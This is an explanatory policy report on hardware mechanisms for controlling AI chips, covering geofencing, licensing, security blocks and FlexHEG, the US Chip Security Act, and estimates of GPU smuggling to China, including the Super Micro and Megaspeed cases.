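Geofencing, at least in its stronger form, is one way to limit a chip remotely. *The Closing Window* (2026), which warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that new chips should have to prove their location securely to function. A chip can do this by running the ping method in reverse and timing a landmark's signed reply itself. If a landmark in Singapore replies quickly enough, a chip in Johor keeps running normally. Otherwise, it enters a restricted mode.

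A geofence relies on the chip's own timer, so it needs better protection against tampering than an ordinary location check, in which a distant server does the timing. If smugglers in Shenzhen could slow the chip's timer to about a ninth of its proper speed, the 26-millisecond round trip to Singapore would look like 3 milliseconds.

A geofence based on landmarks also lets whoever runs the landmarks switch chips off. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes, that party can decide which places are permitted, and if the chips identify themselves when they call, it can disable a particular chip by not answering it. The chip would stop working even if it were still in Johor. A geofence based on satellite signals would avoid this because the chip needs no reply, but satellite signals are easy to fake.

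### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker who gets past a single firmware lock can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small, separate locks, called security blocks, into the silicon. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work. One might contain the switch that sends packets of data left or right according to their address. If enough of these parts fail, the chip's results are useless.

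Each block generates its own random number, which the owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser signs the number, and the signed number serves as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation and resets to zero whenever the power comes on. The owner cannot stockpile licences because each one works only for the number the block has just generated.

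An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without harming the working circuits next to them, whereas attackers on computer systems usually need only one success. Petrie would put the security transistors right beside the ones they control, so that any cut risks ruining both. The blocks contain only the public key, so an attacker would learn nothing useful by taking one apart.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. The signature check takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors. Even at 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half of one percent.

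The design has other drawbacks. An undetected flaw in the blocks could stop a lawful owner's chips. Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, and operators of isolated facilities may object to any regular outgoing message they cannot easily interpret. Petrie would wire the public key permanently into the circuit, which prevents tampering but presumably means that nobody could transfer control to a different authority after manufacture. If the authoriser lost every copy of its secret key, the chips would become permanently unusable. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and issuing licences that last long enough, such as several days, for operators to restore a broken connection or carry the messages by hand.

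Ansari also points to a physical weakness. The blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no single protective barrier around them, so an attacker can reach each one. Only tests on real chips could settle whether thousands of exposed blocks are harder to defeat than one well-protected block, and nobody has yet built a chip that has them.

### A guard processor in a sealed case

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, takes the opposite approach and puts all the control in one protected place. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple developed the proposal for ARIA, a British government research funder. They would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes between them. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would trigger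 a circuit that erases the secret keys. The makers could also design the circuit to blow fuses that ruin the chip. It would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody could set it off remotely.

The guarantee processor can enforce much finer rules than "run" or "stop". For example, it could enforce a rule that nobody may train a model with more than 8 units of computation. Each processor attaches a signed receipt to its results, stating how much computation went into them. If one device has contributed 2 units and another 3, their combined result carries a receipt for 5. If a third device then tries to add 4 more, the total would be 9, so its guarantee processor blocks the step. An inspector could later verify that the model stayed within the limit without learning anything else about it.

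Some rules cannot be enforced by any such device. Searching a program for security holes, for example, is the same computation whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them. A developer could also split one large system into several smaller models and train each under the limit. The FlexHEG proposal predicts that the smaller models would perform worse than a single large one, so it proposes setting limits with some margin.

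FlexHEG doesn't have to include an off-switch. Its designers describe a version that only verifies claims and lets the owner choose what to prove and to whom. Other versions would require an operating licence, or a firmware update about every three months, and the guarantee processor would block the chip without it. The compulsory update has an ordinary security purpose, but it gives control to whoever can withhold the update. To limit that control, the designers suggest a baseline set of rules that the chip would fall back on when a licence or ruleset expired. It might still run in small clusters, or run particular programs that the authorities had approved in advance. The designers admit that this would be hard to build, since nobody could reliably correct a mistake in rules that an owner is free to keep.

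A full version would take years, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also covers retrofits, firmware changes and the reuse of the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to other machines. Ansari's objections concern the sealed design. One guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all its traffic through a second processor would slow the chip.

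### What exists today

Most of the technology needed is already sold in commercial chips. The H100's product documents describe secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the chip has the essential hardware for firmware-based licensing, though he could not tell how much secure memory is free. Chipmakers also sell features that a licence unlocks, such as Ansari's example of Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to activate functions already present in some Intel server processors. But those customers have little reason to attack their own machines, unlike someone trying to evade a remote shutdown.

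Buyers have bypassed limits on Nvidia's chips before. In February 2021 Nvidia launched a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, with a limiter that detected when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit. By 2022 the mining company NiceHash was distributing software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

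The comparison is imperfect. The limiter had to recognise one kind of program among many, whereas Petrie expects a licence to be simpler because it only has to count. The mistaken driver is more worrying because Nvidia released it officially, and miners who kept it could go on using it. One bad release of licensing firmware could unlock AI chips in the same way, and a government-backed laboratory would have far more money to look for one than the miners did.

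Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence still had no remote off-switch in December 2026, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

Forecasts in early 2024 were fairly hopeful. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND noted that the H100 already has counters for its operations, memory traffic and power use, and that designers could add logic to cap them according to a licence. Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Counting from January 2024, designs would be finished between mid-2025 and early 2028, and the chips would be widely used between 2029 and 2032. Petrie thought a firmware version could be ready within a year.

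Work since then gives little sign that development has begun. In April 2026 Ansari still placed on-chip metering among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He also judged the existing counters, which RAND had seen as a starting point, to be the weakest option against a determined owner, because chipmakers designed them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. He would use them only for domestic rules with cooperative operators. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) likewise found that enforcement mechanisms were still largely policy proposals rather than circuits an engineer could build. It argues for chips that normally run at full speed and slow down by degrees when necessary, instead of an all-or-nothing switch.

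The delay probably has more to do with weak demand than with technical difficulty. Signatures, fuses and counters are familiar technology, but such a lock makes a chip less attractive to buyers, and no law requires one.

### Foster's licensing bill

In early May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips himself, was planning a bill that would have led to rules for tracking exported chips and prevented chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters described the startup restriction as more technically complex than tracking, and Foster said it was time to start detailed discussions with chip makers about how to build it.

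The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, was introduced in the House ten days later. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that it would require location verification. The Act would reveal where chips are but would not disable those found where they shouldn't be, as Infobae noted in covering Foster's more recent plans.

Foster returned to the licence in November 2026, telling MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a system would verify each licence before a chip could connect. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* describes the plan as requiring an active licence for the chip to run at all.

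Those two descriptions would produce different laws. If a chip needs a licence only to connect to a network outside the data centre, smugglers can still train models on it offline. Keeping it offline wouldn't help them if it needed a licence to compute. The bill would also have to say whether the licence expires. A chip that checks a permanent licence each time it starts would still work after being smuggled from Johor to Shenzhen, unless the check also covered location. A licence that expires would eventually stop the smuggled chip, but it would also make every lawful buyer abroad depend on renewals.

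## What would the Chip Security Act require, and what does it leave open?

The Chip Security Act is much closer to becoming law than Foster's licensing plan, and much milder. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let negotiators include it in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Eastland, whose sources said the Act had changed very little. The negotiators had not yet released the final wording, and the defence bill still had to pass both chambers of Congress and be signed by the president.

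Several drafts were in circulation before that agreement. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the Act in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lawmakers then circulated revised wording during the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The most detailed recent House text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the Act's House sponsor, submitted it to the committee that chooses which amendments the House debates, though submission alone does not put an amendment into a bill. His draft is a good guide to the likely law, but Eastland's sources did not say which draft they were comparing with the final one, and some of the Act's effects depend on a single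 word.

### How the bill changed

The original bill of May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Two months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Huizenga says his bill supports the plan, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. But recommending that the government explore a technology is much weaker than requiring it, and The Korea Times reported that the administration still had not endorsed the Act by November 2026.

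Huizenga first tried, and failed, to attach the bill to the previous year's defence bill, using a discussion draft from August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0. This version had a deadline of one year instead of 180 days and made location verification one of several acceptable methods. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, suspects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that pressure from the semiconductor industry lengthened the deadlines. The industry's trade association did oppose the bill that month, calling its tracking requirements potentially infeasible.

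Huizenga's June draft also softened the requirement to verify a chip's location. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, required a mechanism for doing so "to the maximum extent practicable". The June draft requires one only to the extent that it is consistent with recommendations Commerce will have made to Congress a few months earlier. Those recommendations must be effective against smuggling, but also technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technological leadership. Commerce could therefore limit what it has to require by recommending only modest measures.

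The other change is that reporting may no longer be mandatory. The original bill required exporters to tell the government promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. In the June draft, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement. If Commerce left it out, a company whose location check suggested that a chip had been diverted would have no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

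The optional duty is otherwise worded quite strongly. It would apply whenever a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination. That would include cases where a chip stops responding, which is the most likely sign of smuggling.

The defence bill passed the House on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In September Nvidia and its rival AMD sought changes to the Chip Security Act, according to a Politico report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Lau and colleagues describe a later scandal involving Nvidia as the spur for a bipartisan push to put chip controls into the defence bill.

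### Which chips, and when

The Act would apply to the advanced chips and computers that already need an export licence for China, along with related products and close equivalents. Huizenga's draft leaves out ordinary central processors, chips whose main job is to direct network traffic, and products that their makers do not design or market for data centres. Commerce would have to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. The duties would not fall on companies that only manufacture chips, such as the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, but they could fall on the firms that design the chips.

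Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for any covered chip when someone exports it, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips in a new shipment to the data centre in Johor would need one. The H100 already running there would apparently need one only if its owner transferred it to someone else, including another Malaysian company.

The Act exempts chips inside the United States. A smuggler who bought a hundred GPUs in Texas and shipped them to China would be breaking existing export law, but the Act would not have required anything on those chips that might reveal where they went. Makers may well install the same firmware everywhere because it is simpler, which would make the gap matter less.

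The draft does not settle who must comply. It directs Commerce to ask the public which "categories of persons" the rules should bind. These could include the chip designer, the server maker, the exporter and the data centre, each of which controls different information. Nvidia can check a signature but cannot enter the building in Johor, while the data centre's owner can enter the building but cannot check the signature.

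The draft also leaves open which destinations are forbidden. The list starts with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and adds "any other country determined by the Secretary" of Commerce. The draft sets no test for adding a country.

### Four kinds of mechanism

Commerce could accept any of the following as a chip security mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
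- periodic statements by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location checks
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The draft calls the company statements "attestations", but a person at the company signs them, not the chip. The company must be American, the subsidiary of an American company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also be satisfied that the American company keeps continuous control of its chips, including their repair and disposal. This option would suit a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. It is less clear what a reliable foreign company would have to prove, because the control condition mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries.

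Commerce could also set different rules for different regions and companies. It might require daily pings from the cloud company in Johor but accept a yearly declaration from an American competitor nearby. That could be a sensible use of limited staff, since diversion risks differ, but the Johor company would have reason to complain if it had never done anything wrong.

*UNANIMOUS*, the announcement of the March vote from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, described the Act as requiring chip manufacturers "to implement technical security measures". That overstates the requirement, because the committee's version already accepted audits, which are not technical measures in any ordinary sense. A Commerce Secretary who disliked the Act could probably comply by scheduling inspections and collecting declarations, without requiring any location pings.

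Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that a smuggler who knows the date in advance has time to arrange the evidence. The alleged scheme involving replica servers shows how an owner might do that. The draft does not prohibit Commerce from ordering random visits at short notice, but it does not require them.

Still, there is a decent argument for the flexibility, because a law that required pings everywhere would either exclude lawful data centres that have no internet connection or need many exemptions. But the same flexibility permits both a strict system, with pings, random visits and a central register, and one that consists mostly of paperwork.

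Much depends on who runs the Commerce Department. The department has recently issued some tough rules, including November's restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies. But according to Lau and colleagues, licensing records released that month showed that it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of May, though none had shipped by then.

### The timetable

The rules would arrive in stages. The dates in the right-hand column assume that the president signs the Act on 31 December 2026 and that its deadlines match those in the June draft.

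| Time after signing | What Commerce must or may do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Must start assessing possible mechanisms | 31 December 2026 |
| 210 days | Must report its recommendations to Congress | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Must publish proposed regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| 1 year | Must issue the final rule and require mechanisms | 31 December 2027 |
| 2 years, then yearly for 3 more | Must assess whether better mechanisms are needed | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
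| Up to 2 years after each assessment | May require the better mechanisms | End of 2030 for the first, end of 2033 for the last |

Under the original 180-day deadline, Commerce would have had to require location verification by the end of June 2027. Rehman complains that some of the new periods are longer than the time in which AI might change drastically, but also points out that they are only maximums, so Commerce could finish sooner.

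The one-year rule may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so Commerce cannot order companies to invent new ones. This also gives the industry a strong incentive to argue that pings are not yet feasible, because Commerce could leave them out of the first rule if it agreed.

The later assessments cover what the draft calls enhanced mechanisms. Commerce would have to examine how well each method works, what it costs, and whether it slows the chip or creates new security holes. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the method "at-scale". If Commerce then found an enhanced mechanism appropriate, it could require chips to have it at the time of export. The requirement would apparently not cover chips already abroad unless their owners moved them again.

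Under the draft, Commerce may also use its reports to recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. A country such as Malaysia might then get easier access in exchange for more checking, but the Act itself would not relax any rule.

### A record of every chip

The June draft would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip. Commerce could verify a chip's ownership and location however it thought appropriate. To fill the record, it could demand information from almost anyone in the supply chain, including the people who design, make, sell, guard, distribute or export the chips.

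The Act would let Commerce do all of these things but would not require it to. Commerce could run the system without a central register, leaving Nvidia, the server makers and the data centres to keep their own lists. That would seriously weaken a system based on pings, which depends on a reliable list of where each chip should be.

A full register would also be sensitive because it would show where the advanced computing power is, and who uses it, in every country that buys American chips, including friendly ones. The draft applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the present controls. It also directs Commerce to ask for views on how companies should share information securely, and to work out how the rules can operate in countries with their own data-protection laws. It sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep the records and no specific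 limit on their use for purposes other than catching smugglers.

Breaking the Act's rules would count as a breach of the 2018 law, and wilful offenders can face up to 20 years in prison.

### When Commerce could waive the rules

Commerce would have to compare American chips with foreign ones every year. If Chinese makers were selling large numbers of chips without the mechanism the Act would require, buyers might prefer them, and the Act includes a waiver for that possibility.

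Commerce could issue the waiver only if it found that all three conditions were met. The mechanisms must place an undue burden on American competitiveness, they must be inconsistent with national security interests, and Commerce's existing export powers must have failed to deal with the foreign competition. Commerce would also have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The Act would not give Congress a vote on the waiver, though Congress could still pass a new law.

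A Secretary who wanted to be lenient with the industry would hardly need the waiver, because requiring only light audits and company declarations would attract much less attention and would not need a finding that the Act had harmed the country.

### Does the Act forbid a kill switch?

CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches depends on a rule of construction, a passage that tells courts and officials how to read the rest of a law. Huizenga's draft says "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, a geofence or anything else that may hinder how a chip works, or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity.

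Read literally, the word "direct" in the June draft means only that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch. The draft does not ban Commerce from requiring one, as it would if it said that the Secretary *may not* do so. Nor does it say that nothing in the section *authorizes* a kill switch, which would at least force Commerce to find its power in another law.

The clause has some value. The main requirement is for "reliable verification", and without the clause a future court or Congress might argue that nothing short of a geofence is reliable enough.

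Supporters can also point out that an agency needs legal authority before it can order anything, and that the Act's main requirement concerns mechanisms that verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which a kill switch alone cannot do. It would be strange to read a law about finding chips as quietly allowing the government to turn them off, especially when the law mentions kill switches only to disclaim them. Commerce must also prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops enhanced mechanisms, and a remote off-switch would be a cybersecurity risk.

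This argument is good for a bare kill switch but weaker for a geofence or a usage licence tied to location. If a chip can compute only in permitted places, the fact that it is computing shows, in a sense, that nobody has diverted it. A government lawyer could try to fit such a feature under the fourth kind of mechanism, which covers any method that shows a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations.

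The provisions on enhanced mechanisms give Commerce more discretion. They tell it to examine tamper resistance and any other method it considers appropriate "for the prevention of unauthorized use" of chips, which could include usage licences and geofences. Commerce may require an enhanced mechanism it finds appropriate, but the Act does not order it to, so a clause about what the Act directs does not clearly prevent such a requirement. A court might still decide that the requirement is barred because Congress evidently dislikes kill switches, but it would be relying more on the clause's purpose than on its words.

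Commerce might also try to require a geofence without relying on the Act, by making it a condition of an export licence. The same list of disclaimers provides that nothing in the section limits the government's other enforcement powers under the 2018 law or any other law. (The wording fits awkwardly after "direct the Secretary to", but the intention is plain enough.) Commerce already decides who gets an export licence and on what terms. It used those powers, without any new Act of Congress, for the November rule on renting computing to Chinese companies, which Holland & Knight describe. Whether the 2018 law allows a geofence condition is an open question, and the Chip Security Act would not settle it.

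A company would have fewer legal grounds than usual for challenging such a rule. The June draft uses a provision of the 2018 law that exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the ordinary basis for challenging a federal agency in court. The company could still bring some claims, for instance that Commerce had acted unconstitutionally.

At least on the June wording, the Act neither forbids these features nor orders them. It leaves the decision to later officials, although the text contains several signs that its drafters did not want a kill switch. The clause that rules out an order for physical changes to a chip's hardware works the same way, since the definition of a chip security mechanism expressly includes hardware. Supporters would have a much better case that the Act forbids these features if the final text said "authorize" instead of "direct", or simply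 "may not".

### Nvidia's own requirement

Eastland reports that Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, and promoted the software as new technology after the hearing. The requirement would introduce checks like those in the Act through sales contracts, without waiting for the Act itself.

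A contract can take effect faster than a regulation. Commerce would have up to a year to write its rule, while Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer who does not agree to its terms. Nvidia also knows its own chips and already has the servers. If Commerce later accepted Fleet Intelligence as a ping-based mechanism, Nvidia would have much of its compliance system in place.

Nvidia's rule covers less than the Act would. It does not bind AMD or any other chip designer, and it applies to companies that rent out computing, while much of the known smuggling has gone through distributors and shell companies. The Act would cover other American designers. At least for new exports and transfers, it would also cover chips as old as the H100, which the software's identity check does not.

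The industry will also find it harder to convince Commerce that pings are not yet feasible when the largest chip designer requires customers to install software that locates chips in roughly that way. Commerce would still need to see how accurate the software is.

The other large difference is oversight. Under the Act, Commerce would have to consult the public on its rule, and it could not waive the requirements without giving Congress notice and a quantitative analysis. Nvidia, by contrast, could drop its own requirement or excuse a valued customer by changing a contract.

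## How much smuggling would these features stop?

The research organisation Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of how many AI chips smugglers took into China through 2025. Its figure is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with 90 percent confidence that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Newer chips count as more than one H100 because they are faster. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power, though only 3 percent of the world's.

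### Where the estimate comes from

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total from both ends. For the supply end, it added up the chips alleged in the indictments and press investigations of 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered that total to account for possibly false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undiscovered schemes. For the market end, it multiplied the number of vendors journalists had found in China by a likely range of yearly sales, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a vendor. Epoch repeated both calculations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers. The median was about 530,000 from the supply end and 700,000 from the market end, and the published figure blends the two.

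The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undiscovered. Epoch's central assumption is that the authorities and the press have found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, but its range runs from 10 to 80 percent. If the genuine known cases add up to 100,000 H100 equivalents, the total would be 125,000 at a discovery rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

Earlier estimates were lower, partly because fewer chips were being smuggled. According to Epoch, CNAS thought in late 2023 that the volume was fairly small but expected it to grow. By June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) had concluded that smuggling was probably undermining the controls significantly. CNAS researchers estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and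 280,000 for 2025.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total in Epoch's list. One is the Super Micro prosecution, which Epoch counts as about 80,000 chips in servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say the company that bought the servers could not have stored or used that many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all of it in April and May 2025.

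The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly that the missing 50,000 are in China, and Epoch's model allows that none of them are. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Eastland and Diaz recount in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the case became notorious in November 2026, when Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

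In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found an "insignificant" amount of diversion, tiny compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). On Epoch's figures, the alleged cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. Leaving out Megaspeed and counting only the $510 million in the Super Micro case still gives roughly 60,000 H100 equivalents, or about 5 percent. Even that amount is hard to call insignificant, and the count leaves out any smuggling that has gone undiscovered.

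Huang no longer denies that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed buyers several steps down the supply chain and said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

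### Would a location check have caught them?

If the allegations are true, most of the Super Micro servers never ran at the address on their paperwork. A location check would have shown that a customer had bought tens of thousands of chips but had almost none online. That would be much harder to explain than one offline chip, as long as someone kept a list of the chips and a rule required them to come online by a certain date.

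The deadline for a chip's first reply would matter a good deal. The $510 million that prosecutors trace to China, a fifth of the alleged total, moved in two months or less. With a 60-day deadline, a scheme running at that speed could have moved about the same amount before anyone noticed.

At Megaspeed, a daily count of signed replies could have revealed the gap between 136,000 and 86,000 chips without a site visit, and it would also have shown an inspector where to look. Suppose 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were gone, and an inspector picked ten serial numbers at random and requested a signature from each chip. The chance of finding all ten would be about 1 percent (86/136 multiplied by itself ten times). Nvidia's inspectors had less success with physical checks. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped shipments to Megaspeed after the customer refused to let the inspectors open certain boxes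 at a Malaysian site, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

The case also shows that an early lead does not guarantee quick enforcement. The US inquiry began in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the official timeline in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban. Signed replies might have given investigators firmer evidence, but would not have made anyone act on it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer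 that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips.

### Cost, and who should run the system

CSET concluded in September 2026 that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It recommends running ping-based checks through a central system and having inspectors follow up on suspicious results. The cost of using only inspectors would rise with the number of chips, whereas a landmark server can check one more chip for almost nothing. But CSET warned that significant shortcomings limit the method's net value and have received too little attention.

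CSET recommends that a single body know where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales, because otherwise each owner could blame the next for a missing chip. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer that checked its customers' locations would be looking for evidence against its own buyers. The Megaspeed case shows why independence matters. Bloomberg found that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia had disclosed to the government fell about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

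CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", while IAPS estimated, according to Transformer, that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The two assessments probably differ because the IAPS figure covers the software on the chips, whereas CSET was judging a whole enforcement system. IAPS also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, though rented cloud servers might be cheaper.

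Having investigators follow up 100 cases a month at $10,000 each would add $12 million a year. The total would still be about 1 percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, so cost is a weak reason to reject location checks if they work reasonably well.

### Five thousand silent chips

Suppose the rule covers a million chips, and 0.5 percent of them stop reporting each month for innocent reasons. That would produce 5,000 leads a month. Hardware failure, at 0.45 percent a year, would account for fewer than 400 of them. The rest would come from broken connections, changed firewalls and machines in storage.

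Transformer describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained". If BIS had a dozen officers abroad, each would receive more than 400 leads a month, or about 20 every working day. With 100 officers, each would still receive 50 a month. They could not visit every silent chip, so a smuggler might reasonably hope to avoid a visit.

The officers would have fewer cases than chips, however, because one failed connection can stop a whole hall of servers from reporting. If the average incident affected 50 chips, 5,000 chips that stopped reporting would amount to 100 incidents, and officers could settle many of them by emailing the operator. They could concentrate on new companies with no history, or on buyers with an unusually large share of their chips missing. Large diversions like the one alleged in the Super Micro case would stand out, but a reseller who lost eight chips a month would not.

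False alarms increase with the number of chips in use, while real cases depend on the amount of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is equivalent to about 23,000 smuggled chips a month. The table assumes that all of these chips are registered and stop responding, and also shows what would happen if the checks deterred nine-tenths of the smuggling.

| Chips under the rule | Silent for innocent reasons each month | Share of silent chips that are smuggled, at 23,000 a month | The same share at 2,300 a month |
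|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,000 | 82% | 32% |
| 5 million | 25,000 | 48% | 8% |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 32% | 4% |

If the system deterred smuggling, its leads would get worse over time, because fewer of the silent chips would have been smuggled. After a few years, inspectors might find an innocent explanation for 19 of every 20 silent chips, and Congress might question paying for the inspections. Some random visits would still be worthwhile, because smugglers would return if nobody followed up on the alarms.

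### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America. Trade groups had already asked Congress in July 2025 for a full technical review before it legislated. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia made stronger objections in private that year, saying that locating chips would take entirely new technology, which smugglers could easily fool, according to Freedom Bunker.

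Representative Foster, by contrast, says that when safeguards came up in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account and did not reply when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster co-sponsors the Act, so he has an interest in the story.

Nvidia's own statements and practice are better evidence than his recollection. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia also confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, and it now requires some foreign customers to use the software. The industry can no longer credibly call a basic location check infeasible.

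Researchers have tried location verification only on a small scale and, as far as published results show, never against a determined smuggler. The trade groups wanted proof that it worked at global scale before any law required it. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since hardly anyone would deploy it worldwide without a law. As a compromise, CSET suggests that companies first use whichever method they prefer, and that BIS decide after a testing period whether to make one compulsory.

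The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer makes a broader case against tracking in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). He argues that smugglers can route pings through proxies, while honest companies are left to deal with compliance and false alarms. The proxy argument is weak against a timed check, because a detour adds delay, which makes a chip look farther away. The point about honest companies is much stronger, since they would have to explain most of the silent chips once smuggling had fallen. Hoefer also argues that knowing a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

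### Chips that never move

Chinese companies can also train models on rented chips abroad and copy the finished models home, which no location check would flag. Epoch's estimate excludes this use, which was generally legal at the time.

Megaspeed was already doing this kind of business. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, is its largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries in 2024, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. So even the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found may have been used heavily by Chinese companies. Another Malaysian data centre, A201, is due to open in 2027 and is expected to supply a Chinese technology giant, according to a New York Times report relayed by Hindustan Times.

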